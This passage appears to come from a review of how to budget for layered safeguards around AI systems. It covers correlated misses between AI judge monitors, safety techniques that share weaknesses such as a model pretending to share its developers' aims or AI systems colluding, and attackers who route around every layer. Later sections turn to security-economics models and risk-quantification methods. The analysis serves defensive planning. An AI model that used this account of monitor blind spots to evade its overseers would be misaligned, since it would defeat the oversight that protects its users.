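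The results also depend on whether a referral to a human counts as a catch or a miss. The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. It missed 1.4 percent if referrals count as catches, which makes it the most accurate of the four judges, but an ordinary 9.8 percent if they count as misses. Changing this rule reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The right rule depends on whether someone is there to handle the referrals, so the judge and the human reviewers are complements. A committee that cuts the reviewers to save money also makes the judge seven times as likely to let a harmful action through.

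Yang's evidence against the judges is stronger than the evidence for the rules. The score of 2.1 rests on only 7 joint misses, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5. No pair that included the rules met the standard Yang had set for declaring two safeguards independent. A looser standard was useless because two plainly correlated judges also met it. Yang can conclude only that the tests found no correlation between the rules and the judges. Yang also developed the rule-based tool, and the tool's project supplied all three sets of actions. On a set from another team, where every safeguard missed most cases, the pairs with the rules were roughly midway between independence and complete overlap.

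Even the separate miss rates were unstable. In 50 of 112 batches, one of the judges was an older model than the one Yang had requested, usually without warning. A newer version of another judge missed 95 harmful actions, while its predecessor missed 21 when Yang tested it separately. The gap between the two types of pair remained despite these changes, but any budget paper that cites a miss rate should record which model produced it and when.

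### Overlap that nobody has measured

Dung and Mai examine overlap one step earlier, in the techniques developers use to train or design safe models. They compare seven techniques with seven conditions under which they might fail, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, AI systems that collude, or a sudden jump in ability. Three of the techniques have nearly the same weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version in which an AI gives the feedback, and the use of a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model share five, and the last two also share a sixth, collusion.

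These three techniques are also the easiest to add to current methods. Other combinations share fewer weaknesses. Debate, for example, trains two AI systems to expose each other's errors in front of a human judge, while representation engineering changes a model's internal representations directly. Dung and Mai judge that these two clearly share only one weakness: either may produce a model that behaves well in training and dangerously elsewhere. They conclude that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over one that fails less often but in the same conditions as the rest.

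Dung and Mai compare the techniques by reasoning about each one, not by counting failures, and they don't estimate how likely any of the seven conditions is. Two techniques that share five unlikely weaknesses could therefore be a better pair than two that share one likely weakness. The entries are also open to dispute. The summary table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the accompanying text says it may be prone to them. Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory. It can help a safety lead decide which overlaps to test, but it can't provide a joint miss rate.

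Patil estimates how often layers fail together by assuming a correlation between their failures. For one type of attack on a government chatbot, Patil estimates that four layers would miss 30, 15, 20 and 5 percent of attempts. If the layers failed independently, all four would miss 0.045 percent. The published figure is 0.8 percent at an assumed correlation of 0.3, and 8.2 percent at 0.7, which is more than 180 times the figure for independent layers. Patil acknowledges that the correlation "is itself an estimate" and calls for measurements. Until someone makes them, the range mostly reflects the choice of assumption.

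The range is also doubtful because the formula printed with it gives 4.3 percent at a correlation of 0.7, not 8.2. And 8.2 percent is more than the human reviewers, the best layer, would miss alone at their 5 percent rate, which is impossible if every layer checks every attack. But the 5 percent applies only to cases the system has flagged. An attack that no earlier layer flags never reaches a reviewer, so multiplying by 5 percent counts the reviewers as stopping attacks they would never see. The retailer's CISO could easily make the same mistake with the two analysts.

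Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023 and ran automated attacks against the full stack and against each safeguard separately. In every comparison precise enough to be conclusive, combining the separate results underestimated how often attacks succeeded against the full stack. It also underestimated how often the stack wrongly refused ordinary users, predicting a rate of 60 percent when the measured rate was 83 percent.

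Much of the overlap came from differences in how difficult the requests were. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that these differences accounted for 71 percent of the association between safeguards when the strongest one was left out. Yang's estimates for pairs of AI judges range from 32 to 62 percent, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts referrals. Neither study could determine whether the rest came from similarities in how the safeguards work. This uncertainty makes it harder to decide what to buy next, though it doesn't change what a stack misses today. If hard cases are the main problem, another product that performs poorly on the same cases will add little, even if a different company makes it.

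### Opponents who adapt

A safeguard's miss rate depends on the attacker. The strongest safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack let through 3 percent of one automated attacker's attempts, but a different attacker got through 19 percent of the time with a thirtieth of the effort. Yang warns that a score near 2 offers no assurance against an attack aimed at the cases both safeguards miss.

OscarD goes further, arguing that an intelligent opponent can study every layer and find a route through the weakest point of each. Additional weak layers may barely hinder an opponent above a certain level of skill, in which case one very secure layer would be better than many ordinary ones. Extra layers also make a system harder to understand, and interactions between them can create new vulnerabilities. If this is right, a long list of safeguards may reassure a board without protecting the organization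 from the people it fears most.

Layers that an opponent will eventually defeat can still cause delay, use up the opponent's resources and reveal that an attack is under way, as OscarD also acknowledges. Their value depends on whether anyone is watching. Suppose an attacker keeps trying to get past A, B and C, and each attempt has an independent 2.4 percent chance of success. With nobody watching, the attacker has a 91 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If each blocked attempt has a 10 percent chance of leading staff to shut the attacker out for good, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds falls to about 20 percent.

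With the same staff but only safeguard A, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the staff notice would be about 71 percent, because the attacker would need fewer attempts and the staff would have fewer chances to notice. If C misses everything that B misses, the chance is about 39 percent. Overlap therefore also weakens the argument that layers delay attackers, and a safety lead who relies on that argument needs to include the monitoring staff in the request.

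The calculation favors the defender. An attacker who returns under a new name starts again, and one who succeeds within the first few attempts gives the staff little to notice. Against attackers that capable, OscarD's objection largely stands. It matters most where a single success would be catastrophic, since detecting the attack afterwards would not undo the harm. A retailer's assistant is more likely to face someone who tries a few things and gives up, and several mediocre layers can work well against that person.

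## Economic models of how much to spend on security

A finance director who accepts that the retailer's safeguards depend on each other still has to decide how much to spend on them in total. The best-known answer is a model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland, usually quoted as a rule that a firm should spend no more than 37 percent of its expected loss. Gordon told Smith Brain Trust (2022), a publication of the university's business school, that the US Better Business Bureau had recommended the model to small businesses. However, the rule depends on conditions that some stacks of safeguards don't meet.

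### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm deciding how much more to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. The potential loss L is the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The firm spends an amount z, which lowers the probability of a successful attack from v to S(z,v). Its expected loss falls from vL to S(z,v)L, so the net benefit is

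(v − S(z,v))L − z.

The firm chooses the z that maximizes this. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers S, but by less than the one before, and that S approaches zero without reaching it. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose a breach would cost a firm L = $10 million, its probability is v = 0.6 with no added security, and spending z million dollars lowers that probability to S = 0.6/(z + 1). The expected loss then falls from $6 million to $6/(z + 1) million. One more dollar reduces it by 6/(z + 1)² dollars, so total expected cost is lowest when this equals 1, at z = √6 − 1, or about $1.45 million. The remaining expected loss is about $2.45 million, which brings the total, including the security spending, to about $3.90 million instead of $6 million.

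Gordon and Loeb proved that the best z never exceeds vL/e, or about 37 percent of the expected loss, for two broad classes of S. These are S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how much protection a dollar buys. In the example, the ceiling is $2.21 million. A firm that spent that much would reduce its expected loss to $1.87 million, but its total cost would be $4.08 million, which is more than if it spent $1.45 million. For the curve in this example, the best z never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss.

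The model also implies that a firm shouldn't always spend the most on its most vulnerable information. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives the example of an imaginary appliance maker that spends $4 million on data worth $100 million with a 60 percent chance of a breach, but only $3 million on equally valuable data with an 80 percent chance. The example assumes that the first million cuts the 80 percent chance to 10 percent but the 60 percent chance only to 15 percent, so the initially more vulnerable data oddly becomes the safer. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, argues that the original model lacks a condition on how the remaining vulnerability varies with the initial one. The general point holds without this odd result, because in the second class of S, spending has almost no effect when v is close to 1, and the firm does best to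 spend nothing.

### What the model implies for layers

Identical layers that fail independently fit the model well. Suppose each layer costs c and misses a share m of the cases that reach it. Spending z buys z/c layers, so S = v × m^(z/c). This is the same as S = v·exp(−kz), with k = ln(1/m)/c, and it belongs to Gordon and Loeb's second class. The best amount to spend is

z = ln(kvL)/k,

or nothing if kvL is below 1. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(kvL)/(kvL). The function ln(x)/x has its highest value, 1/e, at x = e, so spending never exceeds vL/e and reaches it only when k = e/(vL).

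A hypothetical organization has an expected loss of $100 million and can buy layers for $6 million each. It can't buy half a layer, so the table compares whole numbers of layers.

| Miss rate of each layer | Best number of layers | Spending ($m) | Remaining loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 3 | 18 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 4 | 24 | 13.0 |
| 85% | 6 | 36 | 37.7 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

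The organization should spend the most when its layers are poor but only just worth having. A large security budget can therefore be correct even though it leaves a lot of risk, which a board may find hard to accept. With the 85 percent layers, the organization would spend $36 million and still expect to lose more than that.

The most an organization should spend is lower when its layers miss the same cases. If every available layer misses the same 5 percent of cases, the calculation applies only to the other $95 million, and that maximum falls from $36.8 million to $34.9 million.

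### When the ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every S that meets their conditions. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by Willemson, shows that it doesn't, using a curve on which a fixed sum removes the vulnerability completely. In the $10 million example, if S = 0.6(1 − z/6)^k with k slightly above 2, the firm should spend almost $3 million, nearly half of its expected loss. The original conditions don't allow S to reach zero, but Willemson shows that one can replace the end of the curve with a tail that never reaches zero without changing the best amount. If one also relaxes a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, k can approach 1. The curve is then nearly a straight line, so the last dollar buys almost as much protection as the first, and the best amount can approach 100 percent of the expected loss.

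Kjell Hausken had already exceeded the 37 percent ceiling by changing more of the model. Some of Hausken's curves are S-shaped, so the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve a lot. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) reports that with such curves, the best level of spending can exceed 37 percent, and that for some shapes it changes abruptly as the vulnerability varies.

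The three separate routes described earlier, where only closing all three prevents the $100 million loss, are an extreme case. If each route costs $25 million to close, the organization should spend $75 million. A committee that applied the 37 percent rule would approve $36.8 million, which is enough to close only one route, and the organization would lose that money as well as the $100 million. If the price rose to $34 million per route, closing all three would cost $102 million, more than the loss itself, so the organization should spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb knew that security purchases come in discrete amounts and defended the smooth curve as a reasonable first approximation. That approximation is reasonable for overlapping layers on one path, but not for complements, which are safeguards that depend on each other to prevent the loss.

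Later mathematicians, Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov, extended the 37 percent result to a much wider range of curves. The condition in Baryshnikov's work is that S is log-convex, which means that each further dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. A short argument shows why this is enough. Let r be the proportion that the last dollar removes at the best amount z. Earlier dollars removed at least as much, so S is at most v·exp(−rz). The last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so rSL = 1. Together these give

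z ≤ vL × rz·exp(−rz),

and x·exp(−x) is never more than 1/e. Independent layers just meet the condition, because each removes the same proportion as the last. Willemson's curve and the three routes both violate it.

Krutilla and colleagues call the condition necessary for the 37 percent result. That is too strong, because closing three routes for $5 million each also violates the condition and costs only 15 percent of the loss. The ceiling can guide a budget committee only if a partial purchase would give partial protection. Nobody can tell from theory alone whether that is true of a real stack, and Willemson saw no reason to assume that any of Gordon and Loeb's curves matches a real case.

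### Attackers who respond to the defences

Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed, so attackers don't react to what the firm does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) lets the attacker invest too. In its model, the defender should generally spend substantially more than in Gordon and Loeb's, and the right amount can jump as the system's initial vulnerability changes.

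AI may also make attacks far more numerous. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS), asks how many more defences this would require. If n defences each fail with probability p, and N attacks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

If ten defences each fail 43 percent of the time, five attacks have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing a breach. By the same formula, 27 defences, fewer than three times as many, would keep the chance that low against five million attacks.

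Security budgets can therefore grow more slowly than the expected loss. In the earlier table, if the expected loss rose tenfold to $1 billion, the organization with 30 percent layers should buy four of them instead of three. Lohn finds a similar pattern for attackers who learn. If 100,000 attackers face 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt carries a 5 percent chance of detection, the chance of any breach is below 5 percent. Doubling either the number of defences or the detection rate reduces it to about one in 100 million.

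However, this result depends heavily on the defences being independent. Suppose one attack in a million exploits a weakness that all the defences share. Five million attacks would have a 99 percent chance of causing a breach, however many such defences there were. Lohn had been more pessimistic a few months earlier. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes an article in which he warned that defence in depth was breaking down against adaptive, large-scale attackers. Both positions are defensible, since the 2026 model shows what independent defences could achieve, not whether organizations have them.

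### Firewalls and intrusion detection

*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) models two safeguards that affect each other, whereas the models so far treat security as one quantity that a firm can buy more of. A firewall blocks suspicious outsiders, and an intrusion detection system monitors the users who get in and raises alarms, which staff may investigate. Stricter settings catch more wrongdoers but also block or flag more honest users. After the firm chooses its settings, users decide whether to hack and the firm decides how many of them to investigate.

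The detector can reduce losses by directing staff to investigate the right users or by deterring hackers. Better targeting always helps, but the effect on deterrence can backfire. In the paper's numerical example, a hacker gains 8 from an undetected attack and pays a penalty of 10 if caught, so hacking stops being worthwhile only when the chance of being caught reaches 80 percent. An investigation costs the firm 2 and recovers 50 if it finds a hacker. Without a detector, 4 percent of users hack in equilibrium, the rate at which the expected recovery from an investigation equals its cost.

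With these figures, under the paper's formulas, 3.2 percent of users hack when the detection rate is 80 percent. At a detection rate of 60 percent, the share rises to 6.3 percent, because staff concentrate on the alarms and four in ten hackers don't trigger one. At 95 percent, it is 3.8 percent, because an alarm is weaker evidence and less worth investigating. The detector then flags 90 percent of honest users, compared with 64 percent at the 80 percent setting. The detector in this illustration is crude, and a better one would raise fewer false alarms. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu prove that the best detection rate equals the gain from hacking divided by the penalty, which is 80 percent here.

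In this model, two safeguards conflict if the firm gets less from both together than from the better one alone. The next table gives the firm's return per user from the same formulas, with the detector at 80 percent. With neither safeguard, the return is 22.40. The strict firewall blocks 86 percent of illegitimate outsiders but also 60 percent of legitimate ones.

| Firewall setting | Firewall only | Detector only | Both |
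|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 22.62 | 23.39 | 23.28 |
| Best for each case | 23.09 | 23.39 | 23.89 |

The strict firewall and the detector are each worth having alone, but a firm that has the detector loses money by adding the firewall. The detector discourages hacking, which makes outsiders safer to admit, and the strict firewall turns too many of them away. With the best settings, the two never conflict. In this example they are substitutes, because together they add 1.49 to the firm's return, less than the 1.68 sum of their separate gains. They can be complements if the firm would otherwise exclude all outsiders, because the firewall then lets some in safely and gives the detector more users to watch.

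The best firewall is also more permissive when there is a detector behind it. Without a detector, it should stop 54.8 percent of illegitimate outsiders and, unavoidably, 13.4 percent of legitimate ones. With one, it should stop 49.4 and 9.5 percent. The detector's best setting is the same with or without a firewall, because hackers face no penalty when a firewall stops them and so don't change their behaviour. *Configuration of and Interaction Between Information Security Technologies*, the 2009 version that the two published with Srinivasan Raghunathan, reaches the same conclusions.

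An AI company with good abuse monitoring could use a filter that refuses fewer legitimate users. If the company later cuts its monitoring staff, the filter's setting will no longer be right, and a calculation that holds the setting fixed will misstate the resulting loss. Monitoring deters abuse only if people fear the penalties. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu warn that a detector may be worth less than in their model if penalties are hard to enforce. Someone who abuses a chatbot through a free account may lose only the account, and monitoring then has to justify its cost by catching abusers.

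### Losses that other people bear

Even a firm that calculates everything correctly will spend too little if much of the harm falls on others. Suppose a breach at the earlier firm, with v = 0.6 and a potential loss of $10 million, would also expose its customers to a potential loss of $20 million. The firm spends $1.45 million if it counts only its own loss, but the best amount for the firm and its customers together is $3.24 million. The extra spending would leave the firm about $0.76 million worse off and its customers about $2.07 million better off, so society would gain, but the firm has no financial reason to do it.

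In an extended version of the model, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues apply the 37 percent ceiling to the total loss, including harm to others, instead of the firm's loss alone. Krutilla and colleagues point out that if the harm to others exceeds about 172 percent of the firm's loss, the ceiling is higher than the firm's own expected loss. A committee that looks only at the firm's accounts would not approve spending that much.

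Data breaches give some idea of the size of the gap. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu, WEIS 2026) combines US surveys covering 41,091 victims of identity theft with records of large breaches, and counts victims' lost time and health costs as well as stolen money. Even its low estimates of the harm from the Heartland breach in 2009 and the Target breach in 2013 are 5 and 18 times the companies' settlements. For the 2017 Equifax breach, the estimates range from $264 million to $1.72 billion, against a settlement capped at $700 million. These ratios overstate how much of the loss companies escape, because a settlement is only part of what a breach costs a company. But the estimates also leave out every harm except identity theft.

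*Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the model to cases where protecting one target diverts attackers to another, so the firm that pays for the protection gains more than society does. This applies to an AI company whose filter merely sends abusers to a competitor, although the company still has a reason to buy the filter.

Customers and governments can give firms a further reason to spend by making security a condition of doing business. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, also at WEIS 2026) simulates a Japanese plan to rate companies' security from three to five stars. In the simulation, companies obtain three stars once about 11 percent of the market uses the system, because they would otherwise lose business, and move up to four at about 66 percent. When three stars cost 50,000 instead of 60,000 in the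 model's currency, companies stay at three even after the whole market adopts the system, because the extra business from a fourth star no longer covers the added cost of moving up, which is now larger.

Kanai and Matsuura call this the checkbox compliance trap. They chose the model's figures themselves, and its cheaper three-star rank also gives weaker protection. A subsidy that lowered the price but kept the standard should work better. Still, the simulation suggests that a customer who requires "a filter and monitoring" may get the cheapest versions that qualify. According to WEIS's *Program* (2026), the economist Susan Athey's keynote described a similar disconnect on a larger scale: people widely acknowledge the risk of catastrophic cyber failures, which AI makes worse, but firms and policymakers do little about it.

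### Assumptions that AI harms break

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm knows its potential loss, but a company deploying a new AI agent may not know its own to within a factor of ten. The effect of this uncertainty on the best spending depends on the shape of S. If L in the $10 million example were really $100 million, the best spending would rise from $1.45 million to $6.75 million. For the organization buying independent 30 percent layers, the same error would change the best number of layers by one. The change could be larger for a company whose safeguards overlap heavily.

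The breach function is also likely to change over time. A new jailbreak can raise S overnight without any change in spending, and so can a supplier's unannounced change of model, like those Yang found when testing AI judges. Krutilla and colleagues partly address this by treating security as equipment that wears out, though steady wear is much more predictable than a sudden failure. If safeguards in the $10 million example lost 20 percent of their value each year and the firm's cost of capital were 5 percent, the firm should build up $3.90 million of protection and spend $0.78 million a year to maintain it. If the safeguards lost all their value within a year and capital were free, the result would be the same as Gordon and Loeb's, $1.45 million a year. A safety lead who asks for a filter as a one-off purchase should therefore expect to be asked how long it will last.

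Gordon and Loeb's model also excludes catastrophic losses and the protection of national and public assets. It assumes a risk-neutral firm, one that regards a certain loss of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million as equally bad. Gordon and Loeb say this assumption becomes unrealistic when a loss could be catastrophic. The retailer can reasonably use the model for fraud and leaked customer records, but a developer whose AI model might help someone build a biological weapon can't use the 37 percent rule to argue that it has spent enough.

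## Methods for putting the risk into numbers

The models of security spending take the chance of an attack and the size of the loss as given. A safety lead who asks for money has to supply those figures, and the decision maker has to judge how far to trust them. Several methods for estimating them are common, and they differ most in how they treat a second or third safeguard.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with probability on one axis and impact on the other. A team places each risk in a cell, usually by judgement, and the cell's colour shows the risk's priority, with green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no arithmetic. But Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

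The proof is easiest to follow in Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that defines risk as probability times impact, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Points with the same risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher impact needs a lower probability to give the same product. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow such a curve. If a red cell shares an edge with a green one, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge cuts through both cells. Part of the green cell lies above the curve and part of the red cell lies below it, so some green risks are larger than some red ones.

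A matrix can avoid this only if yellow cells separate red from green. Cox also required a risk to pass through yellow if a steady rise in probability and impact takes it from green to red, and equal risks at the extremes to share a colour. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets all these conditions. It is green along the left column and the bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow elsewhere. A board may find this grid odd, because a rare catastrophe and a near-certain nuisance are both green. The grid still misranks some risks. If each axis is split into equal thirds, a risk with probability 0.3 and impact 1 is green, while a risk that scores 0.35 on both axes is yellow, even though the first has a product of 0.30 and the second only about 0.12.

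Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. If frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones large, as is often the case, a matrix can do worse than a random choice. In a comment on the blog post, a crewed spaceflight engineer objected that his programme doesn't multiply the two scores. Its engineers define five levels on each axis in specific technical terms and use the grid to decide which risks need a plan. Cox's proof is only a weak objection to that practice, but it applies fully to a committee that compares spending requests by colour.

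Cox also concluded that organizations can't use a matrix's categories to decide their spending on countermeasures. A partial safeguard can lower a risk without changing its category. Suppose the retailer's matrix rates a yearly probability between 10 and 50 percent as medium and anything lower as low. A $2 million data leak has a 45 percent chance, and the filter, the analysts and the limits on company records would each halve it. The first purchase lowers the chance to 22.5 percent and the second to 11.25 percent, so the leak stays in the same cell and the retailer seems to have gained nothing. Only the third purchase, which lowers the chance to 5.6 percent, changes the rating.

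The three purchases reduce the expected annual loss by $450,000, $225,000 and $112,500. The last purchase therefore gets all the credit even though it saves the least, and the retailer could have bought any of the three safeguards last. Once all three are running, removing any one returns the leak to the medium cell, so each looks indispensable.

### Annual loss expectancy and return on investment

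Security teams often call expected annual loss the annual loss expectancy, and they usually work it out for one type of incident:

annual loss expectancy = incidents per year × loss per incident

They then judge a purchase by its return on security investment:

return = (loss expectancy before − loss expectancy after − cost) / cost

The result is a percentage, which a finance department can compare with the return on a new warehouse. With several safeguards, the percentage depends on what "before" means. The table applies the formula to safeguards A, B and C from the $100 million example. They cost $10 million, $6 million and $4 million a year, respectively, and fail independently.

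| Safeguard | Bought alone | Added in the order A, B, C | Judged by removal from the full stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700% | 700% | −4% |
| B | 1,067% | 133% | −7% |
| C | 1,400% | −10% | −10% |

The return on the whole stack is 388 percent. The returns in the first column can't be combined, because they count many of the same prevented losses more than once. The middle column avoids this double-counting, because each saving is calculated from the loss remaining after the earlier purchases. But those savings depend on the order of purchase, so whoever chooses the order determines which safeguard looks good.

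Many organizations rank proposals by return and buy from the top of the list until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, points out that this can miss the best set when the risk reductions are uncertain and correlated. Suppose C misses everything that B misses, and the committee has $10 million to spend. If it ranks the safeguards by their returns when bought alone, it buys C and then B, which together leave a loss of $30 million. Spending the same money on A would have left a loss of $20 million.

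The loss after the purchase is also hard to observe, so teams are tempted to report what a safeguard has blocked. In *Reporting Cyber Risk to Boards*, Dezeure, Webster and colleagues (2022) say the greatest danger of cyber risk metrics is that they come to measure work done instead of risk reduced. The retailer's count of thousands of blocked abusive messages measures work done.

Even a correct annual loss expectancy doesn't show how much an organization could lose in a bad year. Ten incidents a year at $100,000 each have an annual loss expectancy of $1 million, and so does a $1 billion incident that happens once in a thousand years. Dezeure and colleagues give $4 million as the average cost of a data breach at a typical corporation in 2021, and say a major breach can cost more than $400 million.

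### FAIR and the use of ranges

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) replaces single figures with ranges. An analyst estimates the number of attempted attacks in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the loss if it does. Multiplying the number of attempts by the probability of success gives the frequency of loss events. FAIR users long called this probability "vulnerability", but the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Standards Update* explains that version 3.0 renames it "susceptibility".

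For each input, the analyst gives a range that probably contains the true value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from each range, calculates a year's loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a curve showing the probability that a year's loss will exceed any given amount.

Suppose the retailer's CISO is 90 percent sure of each of these hypothetical ranges:

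| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 4 | 10 | 25 |
| Share of attempts the filter misses | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those the analysts also miss | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Loss per successful attempt | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |

The two analysts cost $250,000 a year. At the middle values, the retailer would lose $200,000 a year without them and $20,000 with them. They would save $180,000, so a finance director who works from best guesses would cut the analysts.

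The ranges lead to the opposite decision. If each input is as likely to be more than twice its middle value as less than half of it (a lognormal distribution), the average loss is about $680,000 a year without the analysts and $74,000 with them, a saving of about $606,000. The average is so much higher because the calculation multiplies the inputs together. A combination of many attempts, a filter that lets many through and expensive incidents adds far more to the average than an equally unlikely combination of low values takes away.

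The next table shows a few points on the curve. It uses the largest single incident of the year, which is simpler to calculate than the year's total loss.

| Chance in a year of an incident costing more than | Filter only | Filter and analysts |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 63% | 12% |
| $500,000 | 25% | 3% |
| $1 million | 12% | 1% |

According to Dezeure and colleagues, some organizations state the risk they will accept as an amount of money. If the retailer's board will accept at most a 5 percent chance of an incident costing more than $500,000, the risk is well above that limit with the filter alone but within it with the pair.

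These results depend on using the analysts' miss rate for cases that have already got past the filter, which may be harder than average. Running the simulation won't show whether the range for that rate is wrong. If the analysts miss 10 to 40 percent of the cases that get past the filter, the average loss with both safeguards doubles to about $149,000.

The FAIR Institute also publishes the *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), which describes how controls, its word for safeguards, work together. Prevention is an OR relationship because an organization can keep attackers away, deter them or resist them, and any one of these is enough. Detection is an AND relationship because the organization needs a record of what happened, someone or something to review it, and a way to tell abuse from normal activity. Detection and response also have an AND relationship. In the terms used earlier,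 safeguards in an OR relationship are usually substitutes, and those in an AND relationship are complements.

Suppose the retailer's logs record 90 percent of abuse, the analysts review half of the records in time, and they recognize 80 percent of the abuse they review. They then detect 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36 percent, of all abuse. Software that made recognition perfect would raise this to 45 percent, while enough staff to review every record in time would raise it to 72 percent.

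The model also covers controls that reduce loss only by keeping other controls working, such as an audit that discovers a filter has been off for a week. It splits a control's performance into capability, coverage and reliability. For example, a filter may stop 90 percent of abuse, which is the figure its vendor will probably quote. If it covers 80 percent of traffic and works 95 percent of the time, it stops about 68 percent overall.

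These distinctions make FAIR better suited to a stack than a matrix or a list of returns. But an OR link does not show whether two controls miss the same cases, so an analyst who multiplies their miss rates is still assuming that the misses are independent. FAIR is also harder to explain. *Data Driven Approaches to Cybersecurity Governance for Board Decision-Making* (Modi, Kuzminykh and Ghita, 2023) cites the complaint that it typically relies on software and confuses decision makers who lack technical knowledge.

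### Event trees and layer of protection analysis

Engineers in dangerous industries usually draw a diagram of the safeguards before they calculate anything. An event tree begins with one initiating event, such as an attempt to extract customer records, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fault tree runs in the other direction, starting with the harm and working back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

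The probability of one path through an event tree is the product of the probabilities along it. Each probability assumes that the earlier branches have already happened, so the tree can represent overlap correctly. If the retailer's analysts miss 10 percent of all cases but 30 percent of those that the filter missed, the 30 percent belongs on the branch after the filter fails. This calculation requires knowing the analysts' miss rate for the cases that the filter missed.

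Layer of protection analysis, a simplified method from the chemical industry, follows only the path on which every layer fails. The inputs, as AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists them, are the frequency of the cause, the failure probability of each independent layer and the severity of the consequence. Suppose a hazard starts 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and three layers fail 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01 of the time. The expected number of harmful events per year is

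0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000 years. The company then compares this result with a target frequency, as HSE (2016), the UK's Health and Safety Executive, describes. With a target of one event in 10,000 years, it could drop either of the weaker layers and still just meet the target. With a target of one in a million years, it would need another layer that fails no more than one time in ten. Few other methods answer "When is it enough?" so plainly, provided the company can defend its target.

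The multiplication is valid only for independent layers, so the method has strict rules about what counts as one. AIChE's *LOPA* requires a layer to be effective, meaning that it prevents the harm when it works as designed. The layer must also be independent of the initiating event and of the parts of other layers, and it must be auditable, so that somebody can check that it works.

Companies have found these rules difficult to apply. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. Operators of similar sites later submitted analyses of their own tanks to the regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of these in detail. Most used some data that were inappropriate or highly uncertain, and some treated dependencies inconsistently. Only one tested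 how the result would change with different inputs, and it varied a single input.

*A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes later submissions with similar problems. A high-level alarm earns no credit if it relies on the tank gauge whose failure caused the overflow. Two alarms that need the same operator, or the same valve, may not count as two layers. If the two weaker layers in the example shared an operator and the company could count them only once, the estimated frequency of the harmful event would be ten times as high. Some companies claimed that operators made a given mistake only once in a thousand times, a rate that specialists at the regulator considered very low without strong evidence. One engineer did not know where his company's error rates came from, only that the company had always used them.

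Chambers and Pearson also warn that past error rates already reflect the safeguards in place at the time. If the retailer's CISO estimates the filter's miss rate from incidents that caused harm while the analysts were at work, multiplying it by the analysts' miss rate would count the analysts' effect twice.

Few AI safeguards would clearly qualify as layers. A permission check on each customer record comes closest, because it blocks requests for forbidden records, works independently of the model, and can be tested by an auditor. But it does nothing about abusive text, and the consultancy Primatech notes that a safeguard can qualify as a layer in one scenario and not in another. The model's own training gets no credit in a scenario that begins with a user persuading the model to act against that training, for the same reason that the tank alarm gets none when the gauge has failed. Analysts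 who read only what the filter flags are not independent of the filter. Alerts and the on-call team depend on each other, so they could get credit only as a pair.

Two AI judges that overlap as much as those in Yang's tests would probably count as one layer. They might also fail an audit if the supplier can change the model without warning, because the safeguard that was tested may no longer be the one running.

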